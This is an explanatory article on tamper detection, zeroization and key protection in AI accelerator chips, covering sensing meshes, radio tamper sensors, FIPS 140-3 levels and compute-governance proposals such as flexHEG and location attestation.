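# Tamper-responsive zeroization and physically unclonable functions for protecting keys in AI accelerators

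## Keys inside AI chips and the people who might extract them

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of machine learning, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). It also stores a small amount of secret data, chiefly cryptographic keys, which it uses to prove its identity and to protect its firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware. Since 2024, researchers have proposed also using these keys to enforce rules about who may run the chip, in which country and for how much computation. Such rules depend on the keys staying secret, but the chip's owner is the person best placed to extract them because they can take the chip to a laboratory.

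Makers of payment terminals and other security hardware have faced the same problem for decades, and two of their techniques recur in proposals for AI chips. Tamper-responsive zeroization erases the keys when a sensor detects interference with the device. With a physically unclonable function (PUF), the device does not need to store the key, because a circuit regenerates it at each power-up from small manufacturing variations.

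### Where a key sits on the chip

A chip's circuits lie on a die, a thin piece of silicon. A package surrounds the die, protects it and connects it to the circuit board, so anyone who wants to look at the circuits directly must first get through the package. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker has much more trouble altering signals that stay within the chip than signals that pass between components. That is one reason to keep keys, and the circuits that use them, on the main die.

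Static random-access memory (SRAM) on the die is fast working memory that loses its contents when the chip loses power. Fuses are one-time programmable memory, which the manufacturer sets and which keeps its contents without power. (Antifuses do the same job with the electrical behavior reversed.) The chip stores a conventional key in fuses and copies it into SRAM or a register when a circuit needs it. The fuses therefore still hold the key when the chip is unplugged and sensors without a battery cannot detect tampering. Designers of physically unclonable functions (PUFs) set out to remove this weakness.

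The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secrets and that every other security check relies on. At power-up, it begins secure boot, which lets the chip run only firmware signed by an authorised party. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this process in two generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. A root of trust on the die verifies a key that Nvidia fused into the GPU, secure boot allows only firmware signed by Nvidia, and the hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. Some devices also have rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe as a version number in secure memory. Without it, an owner could reinstall an old release that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

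### Which stored data must stay secret

Digital signatures use a private key to make signatures and a public key to check them. The private key must stay secret, but the public key needs only integrity, which means that anyone may read it but no one can be allowed to replace it. An accelerator may hold both kinds of key, along with some records that are not keys.

| Stored item | Must it stay secret? | What an attacker could do with it |
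|---|---|---|
| Device identity key, the private key unique to one chip | Yes | Copy it and sign statements in that chip's name |
| Firmware decryption key | Yes | Read the firmware and search it for flaws |
| Root key, from which the chip derives or decrypts other keys | Yes | Recover the keys that depend on it |
| Public keys for checking firmware and licences | No | Replace them, so that the chip accepts forged firmware or licences |
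| Licensing state, such as the number of the last licence used | Usually no | Reset it, so that an expired licence works again |

Someone who has the firmware decryption key can read the code but cannot pass off altered code as genuine, because the manufacturer never puts the private signing key on the chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which AI chips hold licensing state. A licence provider signs a message that allows one chip a set amount of computing. The chip stores the provider's public key, its own unalterable device ID and the number of the most recent licence. It rejects a new licence if the signature is bad, the ID belongs to another chip, or the number is lower than the last one. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until a new licence arrives.

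None of the data in this scheme is secret, though a designer could instead use a key shared between chip and provider, which would have to be kept secret. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same idea throughout the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the design as thousands of small blocks spread over the die, each checking licences independently with public keys that the factory permanently fixes in read-only memory. Petrie lists the extraction of secrets as a threat, but he also lists the use of a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that can edit finished circuits, to bypass a block. Zeroization and PUFs protect secrets, but on their own they do little against an attacker who rewires the checking circuit instead of extracting secrets.

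### One attestation from challenge to reply

A chip uses its device identity key mainly for attestation, which means signing a statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. The party that wants the statement, called the verifier, may be a customer who rents the chip, the manufacturer or a regulator.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number *n* and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
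2. The chip takes the hash *h* of its firmware, which the root of trust computed during start-up. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and any change to the firmware produces a different one.
3. The chip assembles a report *R* = (*n*, *h*, *c*), where *c* describes its configuration, and signs it with the device identity key *k* to obtain a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *R*).
4. The chip sends back *R* and *s* with a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
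5. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key and the signature against the chip's public key. It then confirms that *n* is the number it has just sent and looks up *h* in a list of approved firmware.

The random number stops anyone from reusing a recorded copy of a genuine reply. On Nvidia's chips, the exchange takes place inside an encrypted session between the GPU and the driver software on the host computer. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs may run only after attestation succeeds.

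The verifier learns only that somebody who holds *k* produced the report after the challenge went out. It can conclude that the signer is a chip, and that the chip's root of trust measured the firmware correctly, only if *k* has never left the die. An attacker with a copy of *k* can write any *h* and any *c* into a report and sign it for any *n* on an ordinary computer, and every check in step 5 will pass. Nothing in the signature shows that *k* was copied. Other evidence might, such as one identity answering from two cities at once, and the manufacturer could then revoke the certificate.

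Checks on a chip's location show what a copied key is worth. A server at a known place sends the challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light *c*₀, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds must come from within a radius

r = ½ · t · ⅔ · c₀

of the server. One millisecond corresponds to 100 km. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used this bound with 168 measuring points to place a rented Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its stated data centre, and the same measurements ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The evidence runs in one direction only. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it outrun light, so a fast reply places the chip nearby and a slow one leaves its position open.

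Suppose a smuggler has moved the chip abroad and left a cheap computer at the approved address. With a copy of the chip's key, that computer can sign each challenge immediately instead of forwarding it to the real chip, which would add a detectable delay. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version of this attack in which the owner loads the key onto a second chip in the permitted place. They conclude that location checks of this kind can succeed only if owners cannot read their chips' private keys.

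### The owner as attacker

O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has historically protected the user by keeping outsiders away from private data and trade secrets. When a chip enforces rules on its user, the user becomes a possible attacker. Owners can work on a chip for months without interruption and can ruin some chips to learn how to open the rest. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on proposals for such chips, assumed that a nation state could obtain them in large quantities.

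The motive to extract these keys is also real. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips. Caro (2026) recalls in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Huang said in May 2025 there was no evidence of any diversion.

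How strong the defences must be depends on the attacker. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed the usual classification in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They distinguish three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A large cloud company under domestic regulation might fit here.
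- In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to hide what they are doing, as a front company for a smuggling network would.
- In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. A government that has walked away from an agreement, with the chips already in its data centres, is the obvious case.

Petrie's threat model for the off-switches is similar. The main opponent is a clandestine project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips undetected, and the "ambitious" version adds a nation state that attacks openly.

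Which kind of protection can work depends on whether the attacker fears discovery. A tamper-evident device shows signs of interference to an inspector, which deters someone with a reputation or a contract to lose, if an inspector actually comes. It does not deter an open attacker, who doesn't care about being discovered. CNAS thought tamper evidence could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible. Petrie and Aarne accept it for checking what a chip has done, but for promises about future use they want a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can reach the keys. Ansari, whose survey covers 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance, argues that tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections, is the right standard even when the potential attackers are states. The disagreement is largely about whether inspectors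 will still have access when it matters, since inspections need the host country's consent and a state that no longer fears discovery may withdraw it.

Nvidia commits to much less protection than the open setting would require. Its commitments cover confidential computing, a mode in which a customer can rent a GPU and keep code and data hidden from the company that operates the machine. In the August 2025 revision of Nvidia's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in the scope of protection but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. By basic attacks they mean interposers, devices that sit on the connections between chips and record the traffic. Nvidia counters these by encrypting what enters and leaves the GPU, and also disables a standard debugging port in this mode. Removing the package and probing the die would count as sophisticated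 on any ordinary reading.

The company therefore already treats the operator of a machine as a potential attacker, but it promises protection only against an operator who taps the wiring. The white paper describes no tamper sensor and no PUF. It does describe a limited form of key erasure, in which the system destroys the temporary keys that encrypt a customer's session when the session ends or the GPU resets, but keeps the fused identity key. CNAS wrote more broadly in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

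### From export licences to guarantee processors

Two reports published in January 2024 developed the idea of using on-chip keys to govern AI. In the RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) looked for technical features that could justify exempting certain chips from US export controls. According to Ansari, they found that Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that designers could add logic to stop the chip at a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest option but also the weakest, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging.

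CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and it had a valid operating licence, if the rules required one. CNAS found that many of the parts already existed in products, and said the main technical challenge was making the hardware secure enough. It estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

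Rohlf replied to both reports in April 2024. He thought the scheme resembled digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games. A serious version, he suggested, might have a separate processor that sits behind tamper-detecting seals, can wipe itself, and uses a PUF to strengthen its cryptography. He doubted that any of this would hold for long. He argued that a state could usually overcome physical defences, and would put far more effort into defeating export controls than anyone puts into unlocking a phone. At the least, the cost of an attack should rise with the number of chips attacked. He also objected that unless every sufficiently powerful GPU carries the mechanism, buyers will look for one without it.

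*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) then introduced flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, an open-source mechanism that rival governments could each audit and that should resist tampering even by states. Petrie and Aarne worked out the engineering in April 2025. In their design, a guarantee processor beside the accelerator monitors its use and checks compliance with agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical interference. They also require that nobody can falsify the system's claims with a stolen key. In the companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the most distinctive benefits in agreements between countries. The openly adversarial setting is also hardest to rule out in such agreements, so flexHEG relies on tamper response far more heavily than the licensing schemes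 of 2024 did.

### What exists in late 2026

Fused keys, secure boot and attestation are in commercial use. Nvidia offers them on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs in the newer Vera Rubin system. But Alpay and Alpay note that many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation models, give the customer no access to attestation. Outsiders also know little about how the protection works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered documents and from experiments on the only component with public source code, and relies on reasoned speculation for the parts that experiments could not reach.

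Paid licences also unlock functions on some chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as an example. Licensing AI accelerators for policy purposes remains a proposal. In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip metering of computation among the mechanisms that still need research, and enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature. FlexHEG is still a design, although Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

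Location checking has moved faster. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) says the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays. A talk on Nvidia's attestation system at CC Summit (2026) presented fleet intelligence as an extension of the methods developed for confidential computing. If so, the location reports share the limits of those methods, which, among other things,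 do not address sophisticated physical attacks.

Congress may soon make such a check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). As of 8 December, the House's annual defence bill included the act and two other chip-export bills, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days (summarised in AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

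The act would require little of the chip itself, at least in the version that a House committee passed in March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the department chose audits, exporters could comply without changing how an accelerator stores its keys.

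## Seals and sensors that detect tampering

An auditor visiting a buyer's site can tell that someone has opened a chip only if the chip or its enclosure is tamper-evident, meaning that opening it leaves a trace. A tamper-responsive device detects interference and acts on it without waiting for an inspector. A tamper-resistant device makes physical interference too difficult for some attackers, but not all. A device can have any combination of these properties, and only tamper response needs a sensor. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) treats detection and response as separate steps, since the same sensor reading could trigger wiping the keys or destroying the whole device.

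A numbered seal across the lid of a case offers almost no resistance, because anyone can cut it, and it cannot respond to tampering. It reveals tampering only if an inspector compares its number with a record and the attacker cannot remove the seal intact or copy it. Petrie and Aarne mention that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals.

A potted module has its circuits cast in a block of hard epoxy. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for the company's key-storage devices, classes the epoxy inside one small model as tamper-resistant. The epoxy would also show signs of tampering, but the outer case hides it, so the evidence has to come from a seal on the case. The epoxy's resistance may be modest, since Ross Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, in his textbook *Security Engineering*, says that someone with hand tools and patience can get through it without ruining the parts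 inside. Banks relied on a guard to watch the visiting engineer, but a guard can't easily tell a repair from an attack.

A sensing mesh is a net of fine conductors that surrounds the device and connects to an alarm circuit. It responds to tampering only while that circuit has power. Once the battery is flat, an attacker can cut through the thin layer of plastic and metal without triggering the alarm.

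### How a mesh detects a breach

Banks keep the keys that protect PINs in hardware security modules (HSMs), and most of the known sensor designs come from these devices. The first HSMs had lid switches that cut power to the key memory when someone opened the lid, which erased the keys. Maintenance crews set this off whenever they changed the batteries, and the bank's staff then reloaded the keys. Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the case, so manufacturers added photocells and tilt switches. A dishonest engineer could still disable these sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. According to Anderson, the best products then got a mesh around the entire core.

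The simplest mesh is one long conductor, folded back and forth until the gaps are too narrow for a tool. Its resistance is

R = ρL / A

where ρ is the resistivity of the material, L the length of the conductor and A its cross-section. If a drill cuts the conductor, current stops and the measured resistance shoots up. If a tool presses two neighbouring tracks together, current takes the short cut, L falls and R falls with it. The monitoring circuit stores the normal value R₀ and raises an alarm when |R − R₀| exceeds a threshold.

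Measuring resistance does not detect a probe that passes between two tracks without touching either. Capacitance, the charge that two tracks hold for a given voltage, depends on the spacing of the tracks and the material around them, so it changes when someone removes some of that material or brings a metal tool close, even if every track stays intact. Temperature and humidity also change it, so the designer has to set a wider threshold or correct for these effects.

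Either measurement fails against an attacker who can find the conductor and bridge it, because the circuit then reads a normal value. IBM's designs developed largely in response to this. In the mid-1980s its engineers wound nichrome wire around the device and set it in epoxy. The later IBM 4758 had four overlapping zigzag patterns in a urethane sheet, potted in a chemically similar material so that an attacker would have trouble seeing where the conductors ran. Anderson's group attacked the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never defeated its hardware. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used ordinary laboratory chemistry to expose a live, battery-powered chip inside a commercial password token, which showed that the older approach of setting wires in epoxy can fail against a skilled attacker.

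An active shield applies the same idea to the die. In 1995 the chipmaker STM put a zigzag sensor line in the top metal layer of a smartcard chip, and a break or short in the line would make the chip overwrite its keys. A mesh around a board runs continuously on a battery, but the shield has no power of its own. The chip therefore checks it only after power-up, and an attacker can work on the chip before then. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which Anderson says laboratories rent out for about $100 an hour. A shield in the top metal also leaves the back of the die uncovered, and Staat and colleagues cite a 2013 attack through the back.

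Other sensors detect the conditions that an attack needs. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes each type as able to detect one specific kind of attack, so designers combine several.

| Sensor | What it detects | Harmless event that can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Light | An opened case or package | Authorised maintenance |
| Temperature | Cold that makes memory keep its contents after power-off | A freezing aircraft hold |
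| Voltage | A supply outside its normal range, including the brief disturbances of glitching | A surge or dip in the mains |
| Clock | A clock slowed so that instruments can follow the chip | A cheap card reader with an unsteady clock at start-up |

The temperature sensor is important because cutting the power doesn't promptly erase keys from SRAM that is cold enough. Below about −20 °C, SRAM can hold its contents for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it can hold them for minutes. Petrie and Aarne also propose measuring the rate of temperature change and spreading independent sensors around the enclosure, so that disabling one achieves little. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the sensors check one another and that any of them can trigger the rest.

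### Radio waves instead of a mesh

A mesh is hard to manufacture at the size of a server, and nobody can open it for repairs and close it again. Staat and colleagues tried to replace it with two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits, the other receives, and the signal that arrives depends on every reflection along the way. A foreign object changes the reflections. Their system sweeps from 2 to 9 GHz and compares the strength of the signal at each frequency, a, with the strength b that it recorded when the case was known to be intact. Their measure of the difference simplifies to

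d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

which is 0 when the two agree and approaches 1 when they are very different. A doubling of the signal gives 0.2. The system averages d over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

A robot then pushed needles through holes in the lid to simulate an attacker's probe. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a 0.1 mm thick needle once it was 16 mm deep. Detection is harder in a working server, which has fans, cables and a processor that heats and cools. The researchers tested one for ten days under a varying computing load, using a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm. They first discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal use. With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm, a laboratory analyser detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and a pair of radio chips costing less than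 $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

Those 117 positions were the favourable ones among the 170 where the needle could enter the server. The antennas barely covered most of the rest, and protecting them would take more antennas. Coverage is also poor close to the walls of the case. The measuring equipment sat outside the server, the holes already existed, and the robot waited for each measurement, which took a quarter of a second with the analyser and 0.7 seconds with the cheap radios. Staat and colleagues did not test a probe made mostly of plastic, which would disturb the radio waves less. The system also still needs a battery, because it must treat any loss of power as a possible attack.

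A 7 GHz sweep is likely to conflict with radio regulations, so *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a band of only 20 MHz could detect a 0.3 mm needle in a desktop computer. When the threshold was set with the fan off and the fan was then turned on, 83% of the readings from an untouched computer counted as tampering. Raising the threshold to prevent these false alarms caused the system to miss 77% of the needles.

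To reduce these false alarms, they added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which a controller can switch between two states. By choosing the settings that kept the signal steadiest while the fan ran, they cut false alarms to 2.4% of readings while missing 20% of needles, or to none while missing 23%. The panel also helps against an attacker who uses a replica of the computer to learn how a needle changes the signal, then transmits another signal to cancel that change. Random reflector settings make the change hard to predict, and in a test of this attack over a 320 MHz band, the system missed fewer than 10% of needles.

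Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, in *SoK: A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks*, criticize research on new ways to measure tampering with circuit boards for rarely discussing implementation errors or the design of the whole system. The same criticism applies to the radio experiments. They show that the sensor can detect a needle, but nobody tried to disable the circuit that would respond to the reading.

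### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, took effect in September 2019. NIST, the agency responsible for it, says its requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025*, from atsec, announces a newer edition of the international standard. NIST scheduled certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the US standard, to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

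The standard has four levels of physical security. The table combines the outlines in Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* and AMD's *Physical Security* with Utimaco's (2021) summary of the older version, whose levels are much the same.

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals |
| 3 | Detection and response when someone opens a cover or door; individually numbered seals; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests that the device stays secure under them |
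| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, with no option to rely on tests; protection against deliberately induced faults |

Two products show how far apart levels 3 and 4 are. Amazon's HSM for its cloud key service, certified at level 3 under the old standard, has a metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch. The IBM 4767, at level 4, has a mesh around the whole module as well as voltage and temperature sensors. Anderson says experts could often break level 3 devices easily. He says the gap exists because IBM engineers had proposed six levels and the government adopted only the first three and the sixth.

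A certificate shows that a licensed laboratory checked a particular module against these requirements. It does not show how much an attack would cost, and it covers only what is inside the boundary the manufacturer defined. Good physical protection also does not make the software safe. The IBM 4758 was the first product certified at the highest level, but Anderson and Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make its banking software leak PINs and keys by sending a series of permitted commands.

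In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, but thought that nation states could probably defeat the best enclosures and that nobody could say what this would cost per device. All four are cryptographic processors. AI accelerators are much harder to enclose because of the heat they produce.

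### Heat, repairs and the choice of boundary

An Nvidia B200 turns up to 1,200 watts of electricity into heat, and all of it has to cross any boundary drawn around the chip. A layer with thermal resistance θ raises the chip's temperature by

ΔT = P · θ

for a power P, so at 1,200 W every hundredth of a degree per watt adds 12 °C. Suppose that a designer put a plastic sensing film between the chip and its cooler. If the film is 0.1 mm thick, conducts heat as poorly as ordinary plastic (0.2 W per metre per degree) and covers 16 cm² of chip, θ is about 0.3 °C per watt and the chip would run some 375 °C hotter. The membranes that protect bank modules therefore cannot simply move to accelerators. A layer in this position has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well.

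The other choice is to put the cooler inside the boundary and bring the heat out through the wall. Air cooling would require holes in it. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. A radio sensor would monitor the foam's exact shape. Liquid cooling looks easier to combine with a sealed wall. A closed loop of liquid could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop through an exchanger at the boundary, so no pipe would give access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne report no tests of either proposal.

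The designer must also decide how much to enclose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the flexHEG design, puts each chip in its own enclosure with its memory and guarantee processor, but allows several chips to share one. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they need not fit closely around a particular chip, but they contain more parts that can break. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on the 419 interruptions that Meta recorded over 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips. Dividing 50,000 hours by the number of chips in an enclosure gives the average time before something inside it fails.

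| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Average time to a failure | Main consequence for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1 | 5.7 years | Attackers need tools such as a focused ion beam, but data leaving the die needs encryption |
| Board | 1 | 5.7 years | Connections on the board gain protection |
| Tray | 4 | 17 months | One breach exposes four chips |
| Rack | 72 | 29 days | One breach exposes 72 chips, and there is far more surface to guard |

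O'Gara and colleagues assume an accelerator stays in use for about three years. Over that time, a rack of 72 would have about 38 failures. Restarting the machine would clear some of them, but sealing a rack for life makes sense only if restarts clear nearly all of them or the rack has enough spare chips to cover the rest. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. If technicians have to open the enclosure every month, the security of the keys depends on who the technicians are, as it did for the banks.

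Recent proposals for whole data centres mostly accept a large protected boundary with a door in it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks, inside a guarded building, around the machines that process the most sensitive models. The shielding is meant to contain radio emissions, and the standard still relies on the accelerators themselves to protect a model from hardware attacks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes sheet metal around groups of eight racks, with doors for maintenance, backed by sensors, guards and unannounced inspections. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, leaves the building, the perimeter, the cooling and the supply chain to a separate initiative.

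MIRI's plan is designed to stop a government from smuggling data out of a monitored site, and inspections suit that purpose better than they suit the protection of keys. If a fraction p of the devices show signs of tampering and an inspector checks n at random without missing any, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the devices have been altered, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But someone who wants to copy an identity key may need to open only one chip. If that chip is among 100,000, the same 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

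At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build small enclosures with sensors for AI hardware. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h mentions sensor layers and conductive traces and says the product prevents modifications at the scale of nanometres. This is the company's own claim, and it goes far beyond what any published experiment on enclosures supports.

### Power for the sensors during shipment

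In a data centre, the sensors can run on mains power, with a battery for interruptions. During shipping from the factory, they have only the battery, even though the chip already holds a fused identity key and a thief or dishonest freight company would have days alone with it. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, reviewed decades of battery-backed designs and found that the battery adds weight, makes the device less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. They also saw an inherent conflict, because the monitoring circuit must use very little power for the battery to last for years, but a sensitive measurement needs more. They preferred battery-free enclosures that act as a PUF, a type they had helped to develop.

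Shipping can also set off the temperature alarm, because an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, well below the threshold a careful designer would choose. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay and found them dead on arrival. The manufacturer could widen the permitted temperature range for the journey, but an attacker could then chill the module without setting off the alarm. It could instead load the key after delivery, but it would then have to trust whoever loaded it and make sure that nobody had altered the chip on the way.

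### How many false alarms are too many

Suppose that the sensors on each accelerator raise a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average. For an operator with 100,000 accelerators, the expected number per year is

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100

or about two a week. Over a three-year life, 300 chips would suffer one. As a maintenance burden this is small, since the failure rate above implies about 17,500 hardware failures a year in a fleet of that size.

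The consequences are worse if each alarm destroys a key. The chip can no longer prove its identity, and it would stop working under a licensing scheme that depends on the key. Someone must then replace the chip or give it a new key. An attacker whose attempt failed would also ask for a new key, so the issuer has to examine each chip first, a hundred times a year, to find out whether anyone opened it. The yearly number of alarms would vary by about ten through chance alone, so twenty failed attacks spread over a year would not stand out much unless the examinations identified them. If the alarm disables the chip permanently, as flexHEG allows, the operator has a strong reason to ask for less sensitive sensors.

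The calculation treats alarms as independent, but a cold lorry or a power surge could trip every enclosure exposed to it. With one enclosure per rack and the same alarm rate per enclosure, the operator would see only one or two alarms a year, but each would disable 72 chips at once.

Nobody has shown that a sensor for accelerators can reach one false alarm in 1,000 years. A manufacturer would need about 3,000 device-years without a false alarm to establish that rate with 95% confidence, for example by running 3,000 enclosures for a year. Staat and colleagues measured one server for ten days and chose the threshold to fit those same measurements. Even if the threshold had been chosen independently, ten days without a false alarm would be compatible with about 100 false alarms a year from that server. In the later experiment, the better settings still produced false alarms on 2.4% of measurements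 at the original threshold, which would be 35 a day at one measurement a minute. A designer could make the system wait for several bad readings in a row before acting, but every extra reading gives an attacker more time to reach the key.

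## Zeroization: what a chip erases when tampering is detected

When a sensor detects tampering, the device has to destroy its keys before the attacker reaches them. Soldiers and sailors did this by hand long before chips existed. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes naval codebooks weighted so that a crew could sink them, and Russian code pads printed on cellulose nitrate, which burned furiously. Surprise attacks often left too little time for this, so designers automated the step. Some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case.

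Zeroization means electronically erasing keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. *Tidying Up*, an article by the open-source security chip developer ZeroRISC, lists the main conditions in FIPS 140-3. The device must overwrite every secret with zeros, ones or random data, and treat the overwritten values as inaccessible afterwards. It must also erase checksums of the secrets and indicate when it has finished. The same rule applies to public keys, which the standard groups with secrets as "sensitive security parameters", a term that atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) lists as new.

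At the lowest security level, an operator can do the erasing by following a written procedure. NIST clarified in September 2025 that this option is for level 1 (*FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*). It would not protect an AI chip whose owner is the attacker, because the owner would not follow the procedure.

Ordinary deletion often removes only the reference to data and leaves the data in memory until something overwrites it. A lockout blocks access to the key without erasing it, so someone who can read the memory cells directly can still get the key. Physical destruction destroys the memory and usually the rest of the chip.

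### The time between an alarm and an erased key

Suppose that a sensor needs a time m to measure a change and raise the alarm, that the alarm takes a time a to reach the erasing circuit, and that the erasure takes a time e. The key is safe if

m + a + e < T

where T runs from the first detectable change until erasure can no longer help. That moment comes when the attacker has copied the key, or earlier if the erasing circuit stops working.

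A drilling attack leaves plenty of time to respond. If the drill advances 1 mm a second and the key lies 20 mm behind the sensing layer, T is 20 seconds, and ten successive readings from the radio sensor described earlier would take only 2.5 seconds. An attack through the power supply may leave only microseconds. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for several on-chip circuits, including those of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust.

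| Step | Device | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Radio sensor with a laboratory analyser | 0.25 seconds |
| Measuring | Voltage monitor in AMD's 7-series chips | Nominally 1 microsecond, probably longer in practice |
| Passing on the alarm | OpenTitan, through software | Hundreds of microseconds |
| Passing on the alarm | OpenTitan, through dedicated circuits | At least 0.17 microseconds |
| Erasing | Registers that clear on a clock pulse | Up to 0.1 microseconds at 10 MHz |

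OpenTitan handles tamper alarms in software by default. Software can check whether an alarm is false before it destroys a key, but it takes hundreds or thousands of times longer than hardware circuits. Designers who worry more about fast attacks than false alarms will therefore set the chip to respond in hardware instead.

The device must then verify that the erasure worked. Microchip's *Zeroization Flow* describes a procedure for chips with flash memory, which is rewritable and keeps its contents without power. The controller sets a flag in permanent memory, erases and rewrites the flash several times, and checks the result. It repeats the process until the check passes, and only then clears the flag. If the power fails, the chip finds the flag at the next start-up and resumes. Once the erasure is complete, the chip can answer a fresh challenge with a certificate of erasure, so nobody can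 pass off an old certificate or one from another chip.

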